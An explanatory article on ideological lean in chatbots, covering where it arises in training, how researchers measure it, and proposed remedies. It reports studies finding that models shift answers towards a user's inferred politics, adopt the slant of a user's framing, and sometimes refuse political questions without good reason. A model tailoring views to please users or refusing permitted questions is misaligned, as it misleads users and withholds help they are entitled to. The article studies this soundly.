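# Measures to reduce ideological lean in deployed language models, and whether they work

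## What ideological lean is and what has been proposed to reduce it

Ideological lean is a systematic tendency for a chatbot's answers to favour one political side. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. In most tests, their answers favour the left by American standards. Researchers, think tanks, governments and the chatbots' developers have proposed remedies ranging from audits of the training text to public scoreboards.

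Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked 24 models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two of the answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the ground that ending executions "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and American readers judged it left-leaning. A Google model, prompted to take a neutral stance, gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that "there is no widespread consensus on this issue". Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the study, thinks people may agree about the basic facts of the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most.

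An answer can also lean without taking a position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side and omitting another, amplifying the slant of the user's question, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing a political question without good reason. Amplification depends on how the user words the question. One of OpenAI's test questions is about the role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another, on the same topic, opens with the assertion that the country "is being invaded". A model might answer the calm question evenly but adopt the framing of the angry one.

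Lean is a tendency, so no single answer proves it. Researchers ask a model many questions and compute a score, its measured lean. Different tests can give the same model quite different scores.

Nearly half of Americans occasionally use AI for news, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post test of the leading chatbots. Experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. Together, these findings explain much of the interest in reducing ideological lean.

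### Where lean can enter

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages and then connect it to further systems. Lean can enter at each point.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so companies seldom use one in public products. A base model is probably more likely to produce the views that are more common in its training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection. Only about one in twenty pre-training documents had a political leaning. The models' stances on policy issues correlated strongly with the stances in their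 data, though the researchers stress that this does not establish that different data would have produced a different model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with example answers that the model learns to imitate. In the examples for OLMo 3, an open model whose pre-training and post-training data are both public, Ceron and colleagues counted about six left-leaning texts for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in its pre-training data. The political content of such examples may matter less than this imbalance suggests. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training shifted models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the training data had no distinct effect on the scores.

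Ratings come next. Annotators, people whom the developer pays or recruits, compare answers to the same question and mark which is better. They cannot rate everything the chatbot will ever write, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts, and then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator picks A is

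P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that argues for abolishing the death penalty to one that argues for keeping it. The formula then gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of abolition. A chatbot trained solely to maximise its score would argue for abolition every time, even though 30 per cent of annotators preferred the other answer. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which reduces this effect. Some skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it can still learn the annotators' preferences.

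Tests of reward models have found political preferences, but not always the same ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using data with political content removed, and the left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. Taxation was an exception, where the right-leaning statements scored higher. Elle compared seven reward models with survey answers from American demographic groups and found that they best matched people from the South who had less formal education. The two results can both hold because matching a group's survey answers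 is a different test from scoring paired statements, but Elle's is hard to explain if left-leaning raters simply produce left-leaning models.

It is unclear why training for truthfulness should produce a left lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication of the Washington Post test, suggests that models learn to defer to expert consensus, which on subjects such as climate change is closer to the liberal position in American politics. It also suggests, more speculatively, that because developers train models hard against bigotry, and much of the bigoted text online appears alongside ordinary conservative opinion, a model may learn to avoid both.

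After training, the developer can still shape answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Even instructions that don't mention politics can affect the lean of the answers. The Post told each model to write at a ninth-grade level and use at most 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. Under these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. In the replication, that share was 62 per cent without the word limit and 34 per cent with no system prompt.

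Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Even a model with no lean of its own could write a one-sided answer from one-sided pages. *MillStone* (2025) examines how much the arguments in a model's sources influence the stances it expresses. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, so the test's scores cover only part of what users see. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90 per cent of the time. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't measure lean alone, but it gives some reason to test source selection separately.

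Finally, a chatbot may store facts about its user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT user personas modelled on Republican and Democratic voters, through either its memory feature or custom instructions. Most of its suggestions overlapped, but its answers moved towards the politics it could infer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes shifts triggered by an opinion the user states from those triggered by an identity label, from which the model has to guess an opinion. It concludes that a model's political stance varies with the user. A developer could therefore bring the average answer to the centre and still have a product that favours each user's own politics.

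### Rozado's combined measure

David Rozado measures lean and lists many remedies in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado tested 20 conversational models and six base models, and for contrast included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, with extra training on politically skewed text. Much earlier work had relied on forced-choice tests, political questionnaires that make a model pick from fixed answers. Rozado objected that ordinary users rarely impose that constraint, and three of the study's four measures use free text instead.

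The first measure borrows a technique from research on news media. Rozado extracted 1,000 two-word phrases from the Congressional Record that Democratic members use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans use far more than Democrats, such as "religious freedom" and "government spending". Each model wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado then calculated how much the frequencies of these phrases in the model's text differed from those in each party's speeches. As a check, the same calculation on a million articles from 48 news outlets gave results that correlated well (0.80) with published ratings of the outlets' bias.

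For the second measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It also labelled the comments on public figures as positive, neutral or negative, and the third measure is the difference in sentiment towards figures on the left and the right. The fourth consists of three forced-choice tests, each run ten times per model.

These results come in different units, so Rozado standardised them. A model's score x on one measure becomes z = (x − mean) / standard deviation, and the combined score is the plain average of the four z values.

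All 20 conversational models wrote more like Democratic legislators than Republican ones and made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations. They also tended to write more warmly about left-of-centre figures. Base models leaned the same way on these three free-text measures, but much less, and scored near the centre on the forced-choice tests. Post-training may amplify a small initial lean. But as Rozado acknowledges, the difference could equally be an artefact, because base models often write incoherently and noise pulls a measured lean towards zero. In the combined ranking, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b leaned least, followed by xAI's Grok, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash leaned most.

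The four measures are not independent, although using all four is still better than using one. Three use the same generated texts, and the same OpenAI model labelled the texts for two. A z value also measures a model's lean relative to the others in the sample, and its zero does not represent neutrality, so a good rank means only that a model leans less than the others tested. The ranking also changes with the method. When Hall and his colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers, respondents rated Google's models least slanted and xAI's second most slanted, nearly the reverse of Rozado's ranking. The two studies tested different sets of models, and developers have since replaced most of them. Rozado's general finding of a left lean has held up better than his ranking.

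Rozado's first recommendation is that developers train models for accuracy and keep them from taking sides on lawful normative questions, meaning disputes about values among positions that the law permits people to hold. The death penalty fits that description easily. Climate policy is harder, since an accurate account of the science may itself strike some readers as partisan, and Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that the tension between truthfulness and neutrality may be real. Many scholars think full neutrality impossible, and some have catalogued eight techniques for approximating it. Rozado also asks for:

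- research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output
- disclosure of training data, design choices, feedback processes and measured lean
- legal duties for AI that gives critical advice, and rules on advertising and procurement
- independent organisations that monitor lean continuously, because relying on developers alone is "suboptimal"

### The measures and the claims behind them

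Others have made overlapping proposals, and each rests on a claim about cause and effect that evidence could bear out or overturn.

A data audit classifies the political content of training text. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document that content so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to it. They do not ask for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, and they consider real neutrality unreachable. Expecting audits to reduce lean requires the further assumptions that the mix of text causes the lean and that a different mix would lower it.

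Rozado also proposes bringing a broader range of perspectives into post-training, which in practice includes using more varied annotators. This assumes that annotators' politics affect their ratings and, through them, the chatbot. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) offers some support from a related field. A model trained on experts' labels of emotion in text showed bias about well-known politicians. The annotators' own political orientation was considered the most likely explanation, though the link to their questionnaire answers was not definitive. However, Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained reward models leaned left without any training on human preferences between answers, so changing the annotators might leave part of the lean in place.

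Retraining and prompting change a model's answers directly. Rozado cites studies in which fairly cheap further training on skewed text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, the lean that human readers see in an answer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, to shift models' political positions in several languages. The practical worth of such shifts depends on whether they last outside the test and how much they reduce accuracy or usefulness.

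Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that politicians of both American parties have called for transparency and proof that models are unbiased. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has its own disclosure proposal. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan scholar interviewed by Schaul, wants companies to be clear about their value systems so that people know what they are using. OpenAI already publishes a model specification, a statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Publishing such a document reduces lean only if someone reads it, objects, and has enough leverage to make the company change its approach.

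Another proposal is independent evaluation, in which people outside the company measure a model's lean. The Polarization Research Lab's dashboard already does this. Hall argues in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that until better tools exist, technology executives will in effect decide the ideological direction of their models. Independent evaluation needs scores that stay stable when the test changes in trivial ways. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) checked this for eight open models in 14 languages, using the Political Compass Test, a well-known forced-choice questionnaire, and sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other settings. Most models scored as left-libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably.

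| Measure | Causal claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audits | The political mix of the training text causes lean | The same model, retrained on a different mix, leans less | Lean stays the same after the mix changes |
| Annotator diversity | Raters' politics pass through ratings into answers | Swapping the panel of raters shifts the trained model | Different panels yield the same lean |
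| Retraining, prompting and steering | A change in behaviour carries over to ordinary use | Lean falls on new questions, with accuracy intact | Lean falls only on the test, or answers become evasive or wrong |
| Disclosure | Users, buyers or regulators act on what they learn | Developers revise models after disclosure, and lean falls | Documents appear and behaviour stays put |
| Independent evaluation | Scores are reliable, and developers respond to them | Lean falls after publication, on other tests as well | Scores swing with the test design, or improve only on the published questions |

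Retraining, prompting, steering, and changing the training text or annotators all change a model directly. Researchers can test these measures by applying the change to a copy of a model and putting the same questions to both versions. An audit, a disclosure rule or a public score changes a model's answers only if the developer responds, so evidence that it works must also show that the developer responded to it. A lower score for lean on the next version is weak evidence, because developers release new models often and change many things at once.

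Pressure also depends on the developer accepting the measurement. When the Post published its results, OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce them, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

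## What counts as neutral and how lean is measured

Any score for lean compares a model's answers with some idea of a neutral answer. Developers and their critics often disagree about both what counts as neutral and how to test for it, and some scholars argue that no answer could be fully neutral.

### Why full neutrality may be out of reach

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that no AI system can be fully neutral, partly for reasons that political philosophers first developed about governments.

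Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank lower than others do. The political centre is not neutral either, because moderate views are also a position. Staying silent about a conflict also isn't neutral, since it tends to favour the stronger side. A developer that did achieve neutrality would struggle to prove it, because judging neutrality by its consequences requires knowing how the answers affect users, and judging it by intent requires knowing what the developer meant.

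Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. The training text and ratings may be biased. Language models also generate words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

The philosophical arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they still allow for models to become much more neutral. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A model that argues for one party on every question is less neutral than one that describes both parties fairly, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

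They also ask whether neutrality is desirable. One argument for it is that reasonable people disagree about politics, and a neutral model leaves them to decide for themselves. The arguments against it are that some users prefer a model with opinions, that companies have free speech rights, and that treating both sides of a debate equally could mean repeating misinformation if one side's information is less reliable.

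### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to the entire market. They rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness, and user agency (people's freedom to get the information they choose).

| Level | Technique | What happens | Qualities it lacks |
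|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Usefulness, user agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering the question | Clarity, user agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | Safety, fairness |
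| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall lean | Safety, fairness |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leans coexist | Safety, clarity |

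Some of these goals conflict. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

The first standard requires system M to give roughly the same answer to question x whether the information it holds about the user is K or L. Reflective neutrality requires nearly the opposite. When ChatGPT's suggestions move towards the politics it infers from stored facts about the user, it fails the first standard and comes closer to meeting reflective neutrality.

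The market-level standard requires the variance of answers across systems to exceed a threshold. If every developer built an equally balanced chatbot, the variance would be close to zero and the market would fail the standard. A regulator who wants each chatbot to be balanced and one who wants a range of partisan chatbots would therefore interpret the same scores in opposite ways.

Fisher and colleagues then examined which answer-level techniques current models use. They assembled several kinds of questions and chose the response they considered right for each: a direct answer for questions about how to vote or universal human rights, refusal for harmful requests, and pluralism for political opinions. The study covered ten models, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on it, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), and the paper discusses four in detail.

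On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without disclosing it in 8 per cent of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 21 per cent. Stanford HAI reported that open-source models showed more political bias overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of cases when asked about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers wanted a plain answer.

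These figures depend heavily on choices that the researchers themselves call subjective. GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with only 75 per cent of its labels in a small sample. Small differences between the models therefore mean little. Developers have since replaced all four models.

### Does training for harmlessness and honesty require a left lean?

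Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that chatbots lean left but denies that this is a fault. Developers try to make their models helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusionary content, and efforts to counteract historical prejudice. These reflect a concern with harm and fairness that is central to progressive morality. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which contradict climate change denial and the claim that vaccines don't work, both more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are "actively arguing against AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as intended.

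The part about honesty has some experimental support. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models trained only to recognise true statements still tended to give left-leaning statements higher scores. Hagendorff also cites some political science studies that associate left-wing governments with lower inequality, better public health and less military conflict. On that evidence, an ethics of avoiding harm would tend to favour their policies.

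The weakest point in Hagendorff's argument is the claim that the lean is necessary. Hagendorff concedes that developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, values that conservatives tend to emphasise more. But if developers could include those values and have chosen not to, the lean comes partly from their choice. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Many opponents of abortion think it gravely harms a child, and many supporters of legal abortion think a ban gravely harms women. Two developers could therefore both train for harmlessness and build models that answer questions about abortion differently.

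The evidence about governments doesn't close this gap, because it is largely correlational and people often dispute whether a party's policies caused the better outcomes. An honest model would describe that dispute without assuming that the left is correct.

The lean also varies with the type of question, which it should not do if it followed inevitably from training. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voter questionnaire that asks mostly about principles, with their votes on Swiss ballot measures. The models sided with the left on the principles and moved towards the centre-right on the ballot measures. The paper's preferred explanation is that models become more cautious once a proposal has stated costs. Left-wing parties back change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals of every kind will seem to move right.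 Grok and Mistral, a French company's model, did reject proposals at similar rates whatever their political direction.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports a model whose answers did not lean left, and suggests that earlier studies may have found a lean because their tests did not allow a balanced answer. The paper also concludes that partisan structure inside the model remained intact after training, so it is better evidence that a trained model can answer evenly than that it has no lean.

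Hagendorff also says that neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. That would be true of a model that was neutral about everything, but a model can condemn racism and still decline to choose between two lawful tax policies. The argument does hold in a narrower but important case. When one side's position contradicts good evidence, a developer can't remove the lean without making the model less honest.

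### Questions of fact and questions of value

Balance is a poor goal for some political questions. Giving equal space to both sides is misleading when a user asks whether human activity causes climate change. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", treating less credible views as equally valid. But a one-sided answer about whether the state should execute murderers would conceal a real disagreement about values.

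Many questions combine fact and values. The death penalty raises a hard factual question, whether executions deter murder, and a question of values, whether deterrence could justify them. A model can say plainly that emissions warm the planet and still set out several views on how quickly to cut them and who should pay. A grader will excuse one-sided advocacy if they treat the whole subject as factual, and will penalise accuracy if they treat it all as a matter of values. A model can also seem to take sides when it states only a fact. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may think it endorses that figure.

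*NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, defines neutrality through named editorial rules rather than a single number. Its experts wrote the rules, with examples, drawing on norms from journalism, government and political institutions. If an answer breaks the rules, a second step labels it as leaning left, leaning right or having no clear lean. Critics can dispute a particular rule, which is harder to do with an overall score. The experts' judgment still determines the result, and *NewsBench* acknowledges that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

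### Forced-choice tests

The best-known forced-choice test, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website uses an unpublished formula to convert the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

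The test is easy to run and uses the same questions for every model, but it prevents a model from giving a balanced answer. *The Neutral Mask* points out that the test can't distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one that happens to pick liberal answers when forced to choose.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which used prompts designed to make the model choose an option. When they gave ten models the same questions without that pressure, four never chose an option, and the most compliant chose one for only about three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 answers that the test could not count, 63 argued both sides.

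The researchers then increased the pressure, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 mostly did not, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. A ranking based on such a test partly reflects how readily each model follows instructions.

Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own 2020 chart. The direction of the lean was more stable than its size, and both GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

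Finally, they asked these two models for opinions in open-ended formats such as blog posts, still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any proposition. Of the changes that affected the economic score, about two-thirds moved the model to the right. At least for these two models, the economic lean looked further left in the multiple-choice answers than in the written ones.

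These were the models of early 2024, but later research has found similar problems. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* produced nearly 2,700 sets of scores from four open models and further-trained versions of them. Technical settings, such as the one that controls randomness, hardly affected the scores, but the wording of the prompt did. Results were similar on a second questionnaire, 8 Values. Further training also shifted the scores, whatever its political content. So if a developer retrains a model on balanced political essays and its score moves to the centre, the developer can't assume that the essays are the reason. Training on unrelated text, such as recipes, might have had the same effect, so the developer would need to train another copy of the original model on such text as a control.

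A model can reverse its stance when the same question is asked in another language. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international issues, often requiring a yes or no or a choice between two countries. For disputes between countries with different languages, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to disputed Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. But in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same across all the ways of prompting.

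Researchers disagree about what causes this. Alali and colleagues think the language effect points to pre-training, since text in each language tends to favour the local side. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* finds that Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German, and takes this as evidence that pre-training data did not cause their shared lean. Both could be right if pre-training explains the differences between languages and post-training explains the lean the models share.

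Some researchers still defend the Political Compass Test as a standard probe. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used it in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* because long written answers would have been impractical with 200,000 invented personas and more than 260 million responses. As models took on different personas, the positions of the smaller models covered 14 to 35 per cent of the compass, and those of the largest covered up to 49 per cent. A forced-choice test can show that changing the prompt moves a model, provided everything else stays fixed, which is a more modest use than assigning the model a political identity.

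### Open-ended writing tasks

A more realistic method is to ask models for the kinds of text that users request and check which side the text favours. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, built from real conversations with chatbots. It combines 3,916 templates for writing requests, extracted from those conversations, with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. This makes about 2.5 million prompts, of which the researchers used a sample of 636,000.

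Another model labelled the stance of each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, with a separate label for refusals. It often confused adjacent labels but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

Each of the ten models in the study took the same stance in at least half its texts on 70 per cent or more of the neutrally worded issues. Few people would want a chatbot to be neutral on 25 of the issues, which concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

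A stance on an issue becomes evidence of political lean only when compared with the positions of parties or voters. For 20 of the issues, the researchers had votes from Democrats and Republicans on a website called iSideWith. They calculated

net support = share in favour − share against

for each group of voters and each model, giving a number between −1 and 1. On average, the models were 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. They were not simply copying Democrats, however. Democratic voters split almost evenly on the death penalty, with a net support of −0.04, but the models scored about −0.5.

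This is stronger evidence of lean than a questionnaire gives, because the prompts resemble real use and no single wording decides the result. But the 20 issues are just those that appeared in both sources, and iSideWith's users are volunteers who may not represent all voters. Net support also doesn't distinguish a model that writes half its texts for a policy and half against it from one that writes only balanced texts, because both score zero. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* similarly asked whether perfectly central scores come from diverse views that average out or from consistent centrism.

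Results on open-ended tasks also depend on the language of the prompt. Lim and Röttger gave four models matching writing requests in English and Chinese on 60 issues related to the United States or China (*Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, 2026). On the Chinese issues, 10.9 per cent of DeepSeek's texts were wholly favourable in English and 30.2 per cent in Chinese, while the shares for Meta's Llama were 7.0 and 16.7 per cent. Overall, the prompt's language affected the stance slightly more than the model's country of origin did, though origin tended to matter more on American issues. A reduction in lean measured only in English may therefore not hold for people who use the model in other languages.

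### Paired requests from opposing sides

A chatbot might also favour one side by helping its supporters more. To test this, researchers send matching requests, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. A grader then compares the two responses for quality, hedging and willingness to help. The usual measure of even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the help was about equally good. Anthropic tests Claude this way, and OpenAI's test varies the slant of the user's question.

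*IssueBench*, which includes prompts for positive and negative texts, gives some idea of how even-handedness relates to lean. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to, and against on 197. Many of these texts also mentioned the opposing view, which the user had not requested. Across all ten models, the more often a model praised something by default, the less often it would write a wholly critical text about it on request, with a correlation of −0.58. Even-handedness and lean are therefore related, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

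Graders can mistake a polite response for a helpful one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude's grading with that of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Refusing both requests can also count as even-handed, depending on the scoring rules, so careful testers report refusals separately. On questions of fact, helping both sides equally well may include writing a persuasive essay for a false claim.

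### Readers' judgments

In the last main method, researchers ask readers whether an answer leans left, right or neither way, then average their verdicts to get its perceived slant. This captures something the other methods miss, since an answer can follow a list of rules and still strike many readers as unfair. In the study that Harrison describes, users overwhelmingly saw a left slant in popular models.

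The result depends on who the readers are, since a panel with twice as many Democrats as Republicans could give the same answer a different average rating than a balanced panel would. Researchers therefore need to balance the panel or report each party separately. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) takes the second approach in a large human evaluation, treating an answer as neutral when approval of it is balanced.

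Readers also can't easily notice what an answer leaves out, particularly on subjects they don't know well. They may see an accurate statement as partisan because it contradicts their side, or approve of a vague answer because it offends nobody. A fall in perceived slant is good evidence that users see a model as fairer, but researchers have to check separately whether its answers are accurate and complete.

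### How two measures can disagree

Different methods can give the same product opposite labels. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put xAI's Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Changes between versions of Grok may explain part of the conflict, but a single unchanged model can also produce seemingly contradictory results.

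In an invented example, a researcher asks a model for one essay on each side of ten political issues. All 20 essays are equally good, so all ten pairs pass and the model scores 100 per cent for even-handedness.

The researcher then asks the same model for a short answer on each issue. Eight answers give only left-wing arguments, one gives only right-wing arguments, and one is balanced. Subtracting the right-only answers from the left-only answers and dividing by the total gives

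net lean = (8 − 1) / 10 = 0.7 to the left

Both results are correct. The model helps either side equally when a user tells it which side to argue, and usually favours the left when nobody does. Its developer could truthfully cite the first result and a critic the second.

Now suppose the developer adds an instruction to mention both sides, and five of the left-only answers become balanced. That leaves three left-only answers, one right-only answer and six balanced ones, so net lean falls to (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. Even-handedness was already 100 per cent, so a study that used only paired requests would find no effect. If the developer had instead changed the model to give five left-only and five right-only answers, net lean would have fallen to zero, but no user would have received a balanced answer.

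Whether a model's measured even-handedness or its measured default lean matters more depends on how people use it. Even-handedness matters more to a speechwriter who asks for an argument, while a voter who asks a quick question before an election gets the default answer. The length of the answer matters too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* objects that virtually no real users impose the Washington Post's 30-word limit. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models as people are likely to use them and limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting of the test.

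## Auditing the training data

A data audit measures lean in the text a model was trained on, whereas the tests in the previous section measured lean in its answers. Researchers sample documents, label their political orientation, trace their sources, and compare the positions in them with those in the model's answers.

### How an audit works

The most detailed audit, by Ceron and colleagues, covers two generations of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

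A training collection is too large to classify in full. The researchers' classifier needed about a day on one high-end graphics processor to label 100,000 documents, so they used reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample of N documents in a single pass and gives every document the same chance of selection. The program keeps the first N documents. It then adds each later document, number k, with probability N/k, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. The researchers skipped collections of code and mathematics and removed pages that weren't in English.

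Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political text. The prompt listed cues from American politics, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left. If only one model assigned a lean, the audit used that label, and if the two assigned opposite leans, it used Gemma's.

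On news articles labelled by people, this classifier found 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. It did better on documents from OLMo's own training data, finding 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones and 81 per cent of the left-leaning ones. The audit therefore probably undercounts left-leaning text. False positives are another concern. The classifier labelled about 94 per cent of the pre-training documents neutral, so if it mislabelled just 2 per cent of the truly neutral ones, those errors would make up about a third of everything it marked as political.

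As a check, the researchers used web addresses to identify which outlets the documents came from. Outlets that publish mostly left-leaning articles supplied 1.09 per cent of the documents in OLMo 3's main pre-training set, and right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20 per cent. This gap is better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size, since 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning.

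An auditor who searches by web address can also miss most of the relevant text. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for text that closely matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so an auditor using a list of outlets would have missed them.

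The last step compares text and model. Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, and had another model label whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1 to 1. In the pre-training sample for OLMo 2, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, which gives 0.60. In the sample of example answers used in post-training, the counts were 304 and 9, giving 0.94. For restrictions on migration, the two figures were −0.17 and −0.67.

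The study measured the model's stances using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. It presented each statement in six versions, with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, giving 2,160 answers per statement. This forced-choice test is much more careful than a single run of a questionnaire.

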